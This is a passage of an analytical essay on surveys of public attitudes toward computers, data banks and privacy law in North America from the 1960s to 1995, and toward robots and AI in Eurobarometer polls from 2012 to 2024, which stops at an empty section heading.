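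At least 43% of the Canadians surveyed must have agreed both that computers would bring more leisure and that they would cause unemployment, because 73% agreed with one statement and 70% with the other. The two beliefs are compatible, since a machine that reduces the need for work can lead to shorter hours or to layoffs. Many respondents also weren't sure they would enjoy the extra leisure.

In the survey, 53% of respondents saw almost no limit to what computers could do and 14% said that computers could think as people do, so at least 39% saw almost no limit without saying that computers could think that way. They may have been impressed by speed and memory. If so, "thinking machine" is too strong a name for what many people had in mind, and "immensely powerful machine" would fit the Canadian answers better.

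The Social Survey Research Centre saw "two sets of conflicting attitudes" in the results. People accepted intellectually that technology benefited society, but feared what it would do to them and their relationships. The firm also thought the computer had become a symbol of rapid change in general, because few people knew how one worked. People expected computers to change society more than their own lives, and to change the next generation's lives most of all.

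The firm reported a very strong inverse correlation between people's scores for acceptance of computers and for fear of them, which seems to contradict Lee, but much of that correlation was built into the scoring. The acceptance score added up answers to 19 favourable and unfavourable statements, and the nine statements in the fear score appear to come from the same list. Anyone who agreed that computers would cause unemployment therefore gained points for fear and lost points for acceptance.

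The firm's factor analysis is closer to a fair test, and it supports Lee. One factor, which the firm called "Depersonalization/Loss of Control", accounted for 17.4% of the variation in people's answers. Belief in technological benefits formed a separate factor and accounted for another 9.7%. Two beliefs were evidently not enough to describe everything Canadians thought about computers. The analysis found five more factors, including one for worries about privacy, and all seven together explained only 53% of the variation.

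Researchers who asked about technology in general reached a similar conclusion. In the early 1970s several of them, including the Berkeley political scientists La Porte and Metlay (1973) in *They Watch and Wonder*, tested the popular idea that the public was turning against technology. According to Reese and colleagues, these studies found that people still thought well of technology overall, despite growing concern about its drawbacks, but that no single scale from pro-technology to anti-technology could capture their opinions.

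### Whether concern fell by 1975

Four years after the AFIPS survey, a computer magazine announced that attitudes had improved. Ahl (1976), in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, reported that 37% of adults agreed that computers "dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number", down from 54% in 1971. The share who disagreed had risen from 40% to 50%. If the change was real, it was one of the fastest recorded in attitudes toward computers.

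A fall of 17 points would be too large to be chance even between two random samples of 300 people, the number of adults in Ahl's table, but Ahl's sample was not random. He collected answers from 843 people in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975 through Creative Computing, a magazine for computer hobbyists and teachers. Creative Computing's *Interview* (1976) describes how readers could take part. Students in a course on computers and society each filled in a questionnaire and then interviewed an adult, and the teacher sent the totals to the magazine. The instructions asked for a diverse cross-section of adults, but students probably interviewed parents, teachers and neighbours. If many of the 843 answers came from such classes, most of the adults knew someone who was studying computers.

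Ahl also says that about a third of his respondents had training or experience in computing. In the 1971 Canadian survey, 13% reported direct contact with a computer, and the polling firm suspected that some of them had only handled printouts.

We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose a third of the 1975 adults had computer training, and the others still agreed at the 1971 rate of 54% that computers dehumanise society. The total would then be 37% only if about 4% of the trained adults agreed, which seems too low. If 20% of them agreed, the total would be 43%, and the surplus of trained adults would account for roughly two thirds of the apparent fall. The rest could have come from untrained adults who were friendlier to computers than the general public, or from a real change in attitudes.

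The answer options may also have contributed. Creative Computing's *Computers and Society Questionnaire* (1976) offered a "Neutral or No Opinion" option, and about 12% of adults did not take a side on the dehumanising question, twice the share in 1971. Among those who did, agreement still fell sharply, from 57% to 43%. Ahl compared only questions that were "similarly worded" in the two surveys, so differences in wording may also have affected the results.

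Approval of computerised credit records fell from 75% to 64%, which doesn't fit the idea that the 1975 sample was simply fonder of computers. It fell even though the new questionnaire introduced the subject with a statement that such records had prevented billions of dollars of fraud. People who knew computers well may have had more doubts about that use, or opinion on credit records may really have become less favourable. On a third question, about 92% of adults in both years said that nobody could escape the influence of computers.

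Ahl's article is inconsistent about the ages of its respondents. The text says that 36% were young people or students, but the table lists 300 adults and 543 youths, which would make 36% the share of adults. The table is probably right, because Ahl also says that about a quarter of all respondents thought computers would take more jobs than they created. The table's percentages give 24.6% if there were 300 adults, but 21% if there were 543.

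For these reasons the fall from 54% to 37% is weak evidence that Americans had changed their minds. It is also weak evidence against the idea that attitudes follow employment. American unemployment rose from an average of 5.9% in 1971 to 8.5% in 1975, so people should have become more worried about machines if job losses drove their fears. Yet in the middle of the recession 62.5% of Ahl's adults thought computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated, and 16% disagreed. But people who worked with computers, or whose children were learning to, had good reason to expect new jobs.

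The younger respondents were less hopeful. Only 40% of them expected computers to create as many jobs as they eliminated, and 29% disagreed. They were also less convinced that computers would improve health care (54% versus 79%). In the Canadian survey, older people were more fearful, so the two surveys give conflicting evidence on whether growing up with computers makes people more comfortable with them.

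### Morrison's Australian students

In 1983 Perry Morrison repeated Lee's study in Australia. In Lee's survey, the belief that computers are useful tools had accounted for more of the variation in people's answers than any other factor. According to Noble and O'Connor, the factor that accounted for the most variation in Morrison's survey consisted of fears that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people, make errors and gain power over individuals. Morrison's respondents also expressed a good deal of concern about these things, and he suggested that attitudes might have changed since Lee's survey.

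The comparison has weaknesses. Morrison surveyed students at one university, the University of New England in New South Wales, while Lee had surveyed adults across the United States. Students in rural Australia might have been more worried than Americans in any year. The gap in time was also longer than the publication dates suggest, since Lee's survey took place about 20 years before Morrison's article appeared.

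Using the size of a factor as evidence has a more basic problem. A factor is large if people's answers to a group of questions vary a lot and vary together, so its size doesn't show whether most people agree. Fear will be a large factor if half of a sample is terrified of computers and the other half is completely relaxed, but there will be no fear factor if everyone is equally terrified, because their answers won't differ.

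Among Noble and O'Connor's library users, distrust was the largest factor, accounting for 17.9% of the variation in responses, against 13.9% for positive acceptance. (Each percentage is the factor's eigenvalue, a measure of the variation it explains, divided by the number of statements: 2.678/15 and 2.088/15.) But on average, users disagreed with the four statements most closely tied to distrust, which had mean scores between 4.5 and 5.7 on a scale that apparently ran from 1 (agree) to 7 (disagree).

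The largest factor also depends on which statements the researchers choose. A questionnaire with nine statements about fear and three about benefits will tend to produce a bigger fear factor than one with the opposite balance. Nor do the results follow a consistent order in time:

| Survey | Who answered | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, 1963 | American adults | Computer as a beneficial tool |
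| Social Survey Research Centre, 1971 | Canadian public | Depersonalisation and loss of control |
| Zoltan and Chapanis, 1982 | Accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore | Computer as a beneficial tool |
| Morrison, 1983 | Australian university students | Fears about jobs, dehumanisation, reliability and power |
| Noble and O'Connor, 1984 | Users of an Australian university library | Distrust |

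Fear was already the largest factor in Canada 12 years before Morrison's article, and benefits were again the largest among the Baltimore professionals in 1982. Attitudes would have had to reverse at least twice between 1963 and 1983 to explain these results. It is much more likely that the results differ because the questionnaires and samples did.

Worry about jobs could still have affected Morrison's result. Australia had a severe recession in the early 1980s, with unemployment reaching about 10% in 1983, so students about to look for work would have had reason to think about computers and jobs. But unemployment in Canada was only about 6% in 1971, when 70% of the public expected computers to increase it. Without an earlier survey of Australian students, it's impossible to tell how much the recession mattered.

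Lee's claim that attitudes have more than one dimension held up better than the rest of his work. Reese and colleagues tested it in Texas between February and May 1984 by interviewing 1,076 residents at randomly drawn telephone numbers. They asked whether new communication technologies would be affordable, would benefit more than a small part of society, would give people control over what they watched and read, and would let the government invade privacy. They also asked whether it was essential for everyone to know about computers.

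Answers to most of the five questions were only weakly correlated, which suggests that people were not simply optimists or pessimists about technology. The first two questions had a correlation of 0.54, but the next highest correlation was 0.20. As a single scale, the five answers had a reliability of 0.46, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.15. A Texan could easily believe both that computers were essential (69% agreed) and that only a small percentage of people would be able to afford the new devices (57% agreed).

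### Whether familiarity reduced fear

By the 1980s many people had used a computer, and many researchers hoped that use would make them less afraid. The Social Survey Research Centre had already suggested in 1971 that fear of computers came partly from a lack of information and familiarity. It reported that 73% of the people most accepting of computers could name a computer manufacturer, compared with 39% of the least accepting.

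The firm's tables give some support to this familiarity hypothesis. They imply that about 130 respondents had direct contact with a computer. Around half of them were in the group most accepting of computers, compared with 27% of everyone else. Respondents with direct contact were also about twice as likely as the rest to be in the least fearful group (32% against 15%), but they were almost as likely to be in the most fearful group (14% against 16%).

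Most Canadians, however, knew computers only through the bills that computers printed. The firm compared those who reported any kind of contact with those who reported none:

| Statement | Agreed: some contact | Agreed: no contact | No opinion: some contact | No opinion: no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers will cause unemployment | 69% | 73% | 5% | 8% |
| Computers make individuals seem like numbers | 65% | 51% | 6% | 20% |
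| Computers will make people think less | 55% | 54% | 5% | 15% |

The differences in agreement on the statements about unemployment and thinking are within the margin of error. On the remaining statement, people with some contact were 14 points more likely to agree that individuals were becoming numbers, the opposite of what the familiarity hypothesis predicts. Most of that difference arises because people without contact were more likely to have no opinion. Among those who took a side, 69% of people with contact and 64% of people without it agreed, a gap that could be due to chance. Contact was most consistently associated with having an opinion at all, which fits Converse's account of non-attitudes.

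Fear of computers also varied with the kind of experience people had had. Overall, 29% of Canadians said their family had suffered from computer errors in bills, subscriptions or credit, with 19% of the least fearful group and 37% of the most fearful saying so. Errors may have made people afraid, but people who already distrusted computers may also have been quicker to blame them for a wrong bill.

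The same doubt about cause and effect applies to nearly all the evidence that computer users were more favourable. Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 like computers, and 20 of those 50 start using one. If nobody changes their mind, all 20 users will like computers, compared with 30 of the 80 non-users (38%). A survey would find a large difference between the two groups even though familiarity had no effect.

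Something similar must explain part of the Canadian result, because direct contact with computers was more common among richer people and men. In households earning less than $5,000, 3% of respondents reported direct contact, compared with 26% in households earning between $10,000 and $12,000. Men were more than twice as likely as women to report it. Richer people and men were also less afraid of computers, and might have been even without direct contact.

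Noble and O'Connor found that library users who distrusted computers used other computer terminals less often than those who didn't, and said they were less likely to use the electronic catalogue again. This would support the idea that attitudes shape use, though the influence could also run the other way. The difference was small in practice, because nearly everyone in both groups intended to use the catalogue. Approval of the catalogue stood at 95.6%, even though the same people's opinions of computers in general varied widely, so evidently they could get used to a particular machine without trusting computers as a whole.

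Familiarity with computers may have reduced awe more than fear. The average library user in 1984 disagreed that there was no limit to what computers could do, and disagreed even more strongly that they made important decisions better than people. In Canada in 1971, a majority had agreed that there was almost no limit. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two groups were very different and the Canadian wording ("almost no limit") was easier to accept. Still, struggling with a catalogue search could plausibly have made people less likely to see the computer as a mysterious brain.

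A better test would follow people who had not chosen to use a computer. Nangle's insurance-company study came close, because management installed the machine without giving the staff a say. He found that staff did not generally become more favorable toward new ways of working, but many of them never worked with the computer themselves.

By 1995 computers were part of ordinary life in the United States. *Technology in the American Household* (1995), by the polling organisation Times Mirror Center, reports that 54% of a national sample of 4,005 people used a computer at home, at work or at school. About two in three people said they liked computers and technology, 24% had mixed feelings and only 4% disliked them. These answers are much more favourable than the Canadian ones from 1971, but the question also made a favourable answer easier to give, since a person could like computers and still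 expect them to cause unemployment.

When the center asked the same question in 1994, about two in three people also said they liked computers and technology. Over the same period, the share of Americans who used a computer at home rose from 26% to 32%. If using computers made people like them more, the total should have risen, but only by about 6 points even if every new home user had not liked computers before and then came to like them. A smaller increase could easily be hidden because the center rounded the figure to "two out of three".

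Comparisons between users and non-users were no more reliable than they had been in 1971. People who went online were somewhat less worried about computers invading their privacy than people who didn't (44% against 51%), but they were also richer and better educated. Among college graduates with household incomes above $50,000, 73% had a computer at home, compared with 14% of people with a high school education or less and household incomes under $30,000.

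As prices fell, a larger share of buyers had lower incomes. Of the home users whose households had owned a computer for more than two years, 52% had incomes above $50,000, compared with 36% of those with newer machines. If early buyers were also the keenest, average enthusiasm among owners should have fallen as computers spread, even if each new owner grew to like the machine. Buyers who got rid of their computers out of dislike would have had the opposite effect, because the remaining owners would have looked more satisfied than buyers as a whole. In 1995, 36% of households had a computer and another 9% had owned one in the past, so about one in five households that had ever owned a computer no longer had one.

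## Data banks, privacy and the law, 1965 to 1995

The worry about computers and privacy that Times Mirror recorded in 1995 dated from the mid-1960s, when Americans began to argue over data banks. These were large collections of records about people that government agencies and companies were starting to move from paper to computers. The argument led to the federal Privacy Act of 1974. Pollsters kept asking about privacy for decades afterwards, and their results can help show whether passing a law calms the fear behind it.

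### The National Data Center

In 1965 the Social Science Research Council, an independent body that promotes social research, proposed that the federal Bureau of the Budget set up a National Data Center. The centre would have supplied basic statistics drawn from the records of every federal agency. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (1986), in *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act*, this proposal was what first made Congress worry about the privacy of individual records. (The office, known as OTA, advised Congress on technology.)

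Researchers wanted only statistics, but these are hard to produce without files on particular people. To find out how schooling affects earnings, for example, someone has to match each person's education record with their tax record. The matched file is also useful to anyone who wants to investigate that person.

Committees of both houses held hearings in 1966, 1967 and 1968. Members doubted that the country needed the centre or that it could keep records confidential, and they feared that it would soon outgrow its limited role. They agreed that scattered files were inefficient, but they thought Congress could oversee many inefficient agencies more easily than one efficient centre, and they rejected the proposal.

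People feared that computers would erode privacy well before computers had much effect on it. Alan Westin, a Columbia University scholar, recalls in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (2003) that most of the popular press welcomed the new systems in the early 1960s, until writers such as Vance Packard raised the alarm in 1964 and the mass media repeated it. Westin raised it too, in his 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*. He and Michael Baker then studied 55 organisations that were advanced users of computers, and reported in 1972 that computers had not yet changed much about who knew what about whom. Storing and processing data still cost too much, the software was limited, and organisations guarded their files from one another.

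This timing counts against the idea that people simply respond to what machines can do. The automation debate also began before the harm people feared had arrived. The timing fits the media explanation better, but the writers and politicians often said explicitly that they were talking about the future. Jerome Wiesner, soon to become president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in Computers and Automation (1971) that an "information tyranny" could develop through steps that each seemed useful at the time.

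### Public opinion before the law

In the 1971 survey by TIME and the computing societies, 75% of Americans surveyed approved of one kind of data bank, computerised credit records. But when La Porte and Metlay asked 980 adult Californians about twelve new technologies a year later, data banks had the lowest average score. On a scale from +3 (strong support) to −3 (strong opposition), they scored −0.79, slightly below genetic engineering at −0.70 and far below urban railways at +1.83.

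The wording probably explains much of the contrast. A credit record has an obvious use for the person who wants a loan. La Porte and Metlay described computers storing masses of information about the public's "characteristics and behavior" so that government and business administrators could make better-informed decisions. The benefit in that description goes to the administrators.

They also used regression, which estimates how well each factor predicts an answer when the others are held constant. People's certainty that data banks would do good predicted support about as strongly as their certainty of harm predicted opposition (standardised weights of 0.37 and −0.36). How much people expected data banks to change their own lives made no detectable difference, so the opposition seems to have been based on a judgement about society as a whole.

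The survey also asked who had the most and least say over how computerised information about individuals was used, and who should have the most and least. La Porte and Metlay turned the answers into scores from 2 (most say) to 16 (least say).

| Group | Actual say: rank (score) | Rightful say: rank (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Government leaders | 1 (4.20) | 7 (7.93) |
| Business leaders | 2 (5.91) | 8 (8.12) |
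| Technical experts | 3 (5.92) | 2 (6.49) |
| Members of Congress | 4 (6.65) | 4 (6.95) |
| Courts | 5 (6.72) | 3 (6.92) |
| Consumer groups | 6 (7.19) | 5 (6.96) |
| No one | 7 (7.23) | 6 (7.65) |
| The public | 8 (11.35) | 1 (4.15) |

Californians thought that the two groups with the most influence over data banks were the two that deserved it least. The gap between how much say they thought the public had and how much they thought it should have was 7.2 points. This was the widest gap for any of the six decisions in the survey, which included space stations with missiles and the genetic alteration of unborn infants. The middle rankings mean less because the scores for how much say each group should have are close together, except for the public's. Most people will agree that "the public" should decide, but the result is hard to apply because the question didn't ask whether it should do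 so through elections, a new agency or the courts.

Support for regulation in general was much less clear. La Porte and Metlay (1974), in *Technology Observed*, reported answers to three statements against regulating inventions:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling which inventions are widely produced would make life worse | 37% | 52% |
| Nobody should regulate inventions, because it interferes with the right to choose what to buy | 45% | 47% |
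| Nobody should regulate inventions, because regulators don't know how | 47% | 43% |

They concluded that a plurality seemed to approve of regulation. Only the first statement supports this, because the leads on the other two were less than about 6 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 980. But all three statements were against regulation, so people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given may have hidden some of the support for it. The statements were also about inventions in general, and a person could oppose government control of products in the shops and still want strict rules for government files.

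Opposition to data banks then hardened. In the spring of 1974 the same researchers reinterviewed 472 of the original respondents and questioned a fresh sample of 316. In *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies*, La Porte and Metlay (1974) found that the average score for data banks fell from −0.79 in the original sample to −1.38 in the fresh one. Even if opinions on data banks varied as widely as those on the atomic bomb (a standard deviation of about 2), the margin of error on the difference would be only about 0.26. The share of people unsure about both the good and the bad effects of data banks also fell, from 31.5% to 20.1%.

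In the same 1974 survey, 42% thought that more technology would make it harder to keep personal records private, while 32% thought it would help. Privacy was the only one of ten social problems for which more people expected harm than help. But only about 40% said they often thought or talked about the privacy of records, compared with 72% for the energy crisis and 67% for crime.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

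Congress had already passed one law about personal files, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. In the late 1960s credit bureaus held records on 110 million consumers and had begun to computerise them. The Act gave people the right to see and correct those records but, as Westin notes, set no standards for what the bureaus could collect. Also in 1970, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Sam Ervin began a four-year study of federal data banks.

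The main ideas for a broader law came from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, which the Department of Health, Education and Welfare set up in 1972. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, chaired it. Ware (1973), in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, explains that its task was to identify the harm that automated personal data systems might cause and to recommend safeguards. He drew on the committee's full report of the same title, which made recommendations for both the department and the federal government as a whole.

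"Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens" (1973) centrally proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice. Its main principles were that organisations should keep no secret record systems, that people should be able to see and correct their own records, and that information collected for one purpose should not be used for another. The rules covered how record-holders dealt with the people on file, and did not ban any type of computer or limit how much it could store.

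Congress based the Privacy Act on the same principles, and President Gerald Ford signed it on December 31, 1974. Creative Computing (1976) explained to its readers that a federal agency asking people for personal information now had to tell them what legal authority it had to ask, whether they had to answer and how it would use the information. The Act applied to records on cards as well as those in computers.

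The Act left out a great deal:

- It did not cover state and local governments.
- It did not cover private companies, except contractors that ran record systems for federal agencies. Banks, insurers, employers and shops could carry on as before, unless another law applied to them.
- It allowed an agency to disclose records for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the original purpose, and agencies could interpret this broadly.
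- It created no permanent regulator.

The last omission was deliberate. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* describes an earlier bill that would have set up a Privacy Commission to publish a directory of federal data banks, examine plans for new ones and report any that threatened privacy to Congress and the President. The final Act created only a temporary commission to study whether Congress should extend the rules to the states and private companies. In 1977 that commission recommended state laws and voluntary action by business as the best immediate steps, and advised against a single federal law with a regulatory agency.

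According to Westin, the Watergate scandal and the abuses of the FBI and CIA made the Act politically possible, so computers were not the only reason for it, and perhaps not the decisive one. Watergate was also in the news between the two Californian surveys, so hostility to data banks may have grown more from distrust of the people who would use them than from the technology. La Porte and Metlay's ranking of government leaders as powerful but undeserving dates from the summer of 1972, before most of the scandal came out, which suggests that some of this distrust already existed.

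### The Harris and Westin surveys

The best-known evidence on whether concern about privacy fell after the Privacy Act of 1974 comes from surveys by Louis Harris's polling firm, which worked with Westin from 1978. The surveys asked people whether they were concerned about threats to their personal privacy in America. The table gives Westin's figures for that concern and for his Distrust Index, which combined answers to four questions about government, voting, business and technology.

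| Year | Concerned about threats to personal privacy | High or medium distrust |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 34% | – |
| 1978 | 64% | 49% |
| 1995 | 84% | 71% |

Concern nearly doubled between 1970 and 1978 and then rose by another 20 points. These changes are far too large to be sampling error, though the first may partly reflect different question wording, because Westin gives the 1970 figure without its question. Surveys eight or seventeen years apart could also miss a temporary fall, such as a drop in 1975 that had reversed by 1978.

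Other evidence from the 1980s makes a long decline unlikely. In 1984 Representative Robert Kastenmeier opened hearings on government surveillance by citing a recent Harris poll in which four out of five people believed that someone could easily assemble a master file on their lives that would violate their privacy. Two years later OTA reviewed several surveys and concluded that general concern about privacy had grown over the previous decade.

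It is less certain that fear of computers grew along with general concern about privacy. OTA reported that about half of the public saw computers as a threat to privacy in the mid-1980s, and about half were worried about this in the 1995 Times Mirror survey. The questions differed, but people may have become more worried about privacy in general while their view of the computer's part in it barely changed.

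Most people's concern did not come from personal experience. In 1978, 78% said they had never been the victim of an improper invasion of privacy, and large majorities said they could be alone when they needed to be. Surveys about automation show a similar pattern, in which people see a danger to the country but feel fairly safe in their own jobs. Unemployment doesn't explain the trend either, since it averaged 6.1% in 1978 and 5.6% in 1995.

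Distrust of institutions may better explain concern about privacy. In the 1978 survey, more distrustful people worried more about privacy and showed more support for privacy laws. Part of this correlation could come from overlapping questions, because one of the four questions in the distrust index was about technology. Distrust and concern about privacy also both rose between 1978 and 1995, but two dates are too few to show that one trend caused the other.

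*Public Opinion Surveys and the Formation of Privacy Policy* (Gandy, 2003) found that companies whose business depended on personal information were the main sponsors of the privacy surveys that witnesses cited to Congress. Equifax, a large credit bureau, hired Westin as a consultant in 1988 and became the most visible source of such polls in the 1990s. Consumer groups used the same surveys to argue for stricter rules.

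Sponsorship probably doesn't explain the rising concern, since a credit bureau would have had more reason to want polls showing that the public was unworried. It could have had more effect on which remedies the pollsters asked about. Gandy argues that questions about "balancing" privacy against the benefits of sharing data can make that trade-off seem like the natural way to think about policy, and draw attention away from other questions, such as what companies owe the public.

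In 1995 the surveys began to sort the public into three groups. Westin called 25% "privacy fundamentalists", who rejected most reasons given for using their data and wanted legal protection. Another 20% were "unconcerned", and 55% were "pragmatists", who weighed the benefits and risks case by case. Although 84% were concerned about threats to their privacy, most people were not asking for strict laws in every case.

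### Concern and the thermostat

The American political scientist Christopher Wlezien offered a way of thinking about the effect of a law on the demand for more law in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He studied surveys that asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or the right amount. His model treats the answer as a comparison:

demand for more policy = policy people want − policy they have

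Demand should fall when government supplies more of what people want, just as a thermostat switches the heating off once a room is warm enough. Demand should rise again if government cuts back.

Suppose the strictness of privacy law could be measured from 0 to 100. In 1973 the public wants 50 and has 20, so demand for stricter law is 30. The Privacy Act raises the law to 35, and demand falls to 15. If new scandals then make people want 65, demand returns to 30. A pollster who asked only in 1973 and after the scandals would see no change and might conclude that the Act had made no difference. Without the Act, however, demand would have been 45.

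Policy can also weaken without anyone repealing it. Federal agencies had a few thousand microcomputers in 1980 and about 100,000 by 1985, but only about 8% of the agencies that answered OTA's survey had updated their privacy guidelines to deal with them. Agencies also increasingly matched one set of files against another to detect fraud. Linking separate files this way can do much of what Congress had feared a National Data Center would do. OTA concluded that new technology had eroded the Act's protections, and that the Act did not explicitly cover practices such as computer profiling. In the example, if this lowered the effective level of the law from 35 to 25, demand would rise from 30 to 40 with no change in what people wanted.

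The polls don't allow a proper test of the thermostatic model. The question "Are you concerned about threats to your privacy?" doesn't measure demand for stricter laws, because someone who thinks the law is about right can still be concerned. In the 1978 survey, majorities wanted Congress to pass new laws on health, insurance, employment and mailing lists. The Privacy Act had left out most of these areas, so the model does not predict that the Act would reduce demand there. But the same majorities could have appeared if people ignored policy. To distinguish these explanations, pollsters would have needed to ask, both before and after 1974, whether people wanted stricter rules for federal files.

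### Concern and the issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs, an American economist, was interested in attention more than in demand. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that many domestic problems pass through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public has not noticed it.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Some event makes the public aware of the problem, and people are confident that society can solve it.
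3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive or would require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the present arrangement.
4. **Gradual decline of intense interest.** People become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the laws and agencies created during the alarm remain.

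Privacy followed some of this path. Westin describes it as a minor issue before 1960, when people generally trusted government and business with their records. The alarm of the 1960s and early 1970s fits the second stage, and the 1977 commission's preference for state laws and voluntary action could belong to the third, when ambitious plans meet resistance. He calls the 1980s a period of "relative calm", when privacy was often discussed but was not a compelling political cause. Only one national survey that decade examined the subject in depth.

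Concern about data banks did not fade. This is largely compatible with Downs's cycle, which describes how much attention people pay to an issue, because a person can dislike data banks for years while hardly thinking about them. La Porte and Metlay's respondents were already in a similar position in 1974. Polls that measure only whether people are concerned will not detect a fall in attention.

The 1990s fit Downs's cycle badly. More than 120 national surveys dealt with privacy between 1990 and 2002, and Westin describes it as a leading social and political issue for the first time. Some of those surveys came from companies with an interest in the results, so their number is an imperfect measure of public attention. Still, the cycle allows only for occasional revivals of interest, not for a problem that itself grows, as this one did. Companies had started to combine purchase records with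 public files to build detailed profiles of consumers, and from the middle of the decade the internet gave them much more to collect.

### The laws that followed

OTA lists nine federal statutes with privacy provisions that Congress passed between 1976 and 1984, though some of them, such as a 1982 law protecting the identities of intelligence officers, had little to do with ordinary people's records. Several later laws filled specific gaps in the Privacy Act:

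| Law | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Right to Financial Privacy Act, 1978 | Set procedures for federal agencies that wanted to see bank records |
| Cable Communications Policy Act, 1984 | Made cable companies tell subscribers what information they collected |
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act, 1986 | Extended wiretapping rules to digital and video communications |
| Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | Set procedures for comparing the files of different federal agencies |
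| Video Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | Stopped video shops from disclosing what customers rented |

Lasting concern made such laws easier to pass, but it can't explain why Congress chose these subjects at these times. After a newspaper published the video rentals of Robert Bork, a nominee to the Supreme Court, Congress passed the video law in record time. Gandy adds that the Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, changed key parts of it to try to protect the use of customer data for marketing. The public had not been demanding privacy for video rentals in particular, but it had wanted a law on health records since at least 1978, and more than twenty years later no general federal law protected them.

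By the late 1980s Germany, Sweden, France and Britain all had privacy laws that covered both government and private companies, and independent agencies to enforce them. In 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that would restrict firms' transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The United States had no comparable law, although 84% of people there said that year that they were concerned about threats to their privacy.

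## European attitudes toward robots, 2012 to 2024

The Eurobarometer, a series of opinion surveys run by the European Commission since the early 1970s, is one of the better records of what people think about robots. It asked people across the EU similar questions about them in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Unemployment in Europe was very high in 2012 and much lower by 2024, so the surveys are a useful test of whether fear of machines depends on how easy it is to find work.

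### How the Commission asked

Interviewers normally question people aged 15 and over at home, in the national language. Each survey draws a new random sample of about 1,000 people per country (about 500 in the smallest states and 1,500 in Germany). The series is therefore a repeated cross-section, not a panel. The EU average weights each country by its population.

| Interviews | People | Countries | Machines in the questions |
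|---|---|---|---|
| February and March 2012 | 26,751 | 27, with the UK but not Croatia | Robots |
| Late 2014 | 27,801 | 28, with both | Robots |
| March 2017 | 27,901 | 28, with both | Robots, with AI in at least one question |
| April and May 2024 | 26,415 | 27, with Croatia but not the UK | Robots and AI |

As sponsor, the Commission had an interest in promoting robots. *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (TNS Opinion & Social, 2012), the official report on the first survey, described robotics as a key technology for European competitiveness and stated that officials needed to understand public opinion to improve the image of robots.

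In the first three surveys, interviewers began by reading out a description of a robot. The psychologists Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, quote it as "a machine which can assist humans in everyday tasks without constant guidance". The examples were a factory co-worker, a robot cleaner and a machine for search and rescue after disasters. All three help people without obviously replacing anyone, so the description may have made the answers more favourable, but it should have done so to a similar extent each time.

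The 2024 survey described robots differently. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024) gives the new text, which defines robots as machines for tasks that humans normally perform, with robot surgery and automatic supermarket tills as examples. Before hearing this description, respondents heard a long introduction to digital technologies and AI that named ChatGPT. Pollsters also conducted some interviews by video in Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Finland and Malta.

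It is harder to establish when the questions began to mention AI. GESIS, the German archive that holds the data, lists the general question of 2017 as being about "robots and artificial intelligence", but Gnambs and Appel quote it as being about robots alone. The archive describes the 2017 statements about stealing jobs and needing careful management as referring to robots. By 2024, both statements mentioned robots and AI.

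### Job theft and careful management

| Answer | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Robots need careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Robots are a good thing for society | 76% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| Positive view of robots (in 2024, of robots and AI at work) | 70% | 64% | 61% | 62% |

Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015), an article on a robotics news site, gives the 2014 figures for the three statements, along with the 2012 results. Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a set of Commission slides, gives the same figures for job theft and careful management. The 2017 column is calculated from the changes that the Commission published with its 2024 results, so rounding could make an entry wrong by a point. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational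 training, also quotes the 72%.

Changes in membership can't explain much of the movement. Croatia has less than 1% of the EU's population. Britain had about 13%, which is enough to shift the average slightly. But if its departure alone had reduced belief in job theft from 72% to 66%, the British share in 2017 would have had to be

(72 − 0.87 × 66) / 0.13 ≈ 112%

which is impossible. Sampling error is no better as an explanation. Even if weighting and the clustering of interviews doubled the simple margin, it would be only about 1.2 points for each survey and 1.7 for the difference between two. The rise from 70% to 72% is close to that limit, while the later fall of 6 points is well beyond it.

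In the first five years, the share of Europeans who agreed that robots steal jobs stayed at about seven in ten, the same as the share of Canadians who in 1971 expected computers to cause unemployment. Many who agreed also approved of robots. In 2012, 70% agreed that robots steal jobs and 76% agreed that they are good for society, so at least 46% must have agreed with both statements.

The statement that robots and AI need careful management is a weak measure of concern, since it is hard to think of a powerful technology that doesn't. In 2024 almost everyone agreed with it even in the countries most favourable to robots and AI at work. In Finland 80% approved of them at work and 97% wanted careful management, and in Denmark the figures were 86% and 94%. Romania had the lowest share wanting careful management (67%), but was also among the countries least convinced that robots and AI were good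 for society.

Nor does the answer show what kind of management people wanted. According to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, 84% thought AI needed careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". The statement that people agreed with mentioned neither privacy nor transparency. (A European question of 2026 on regulating AI comes closer to measuring demand for laws.)

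### The decline from 2012 to 2017

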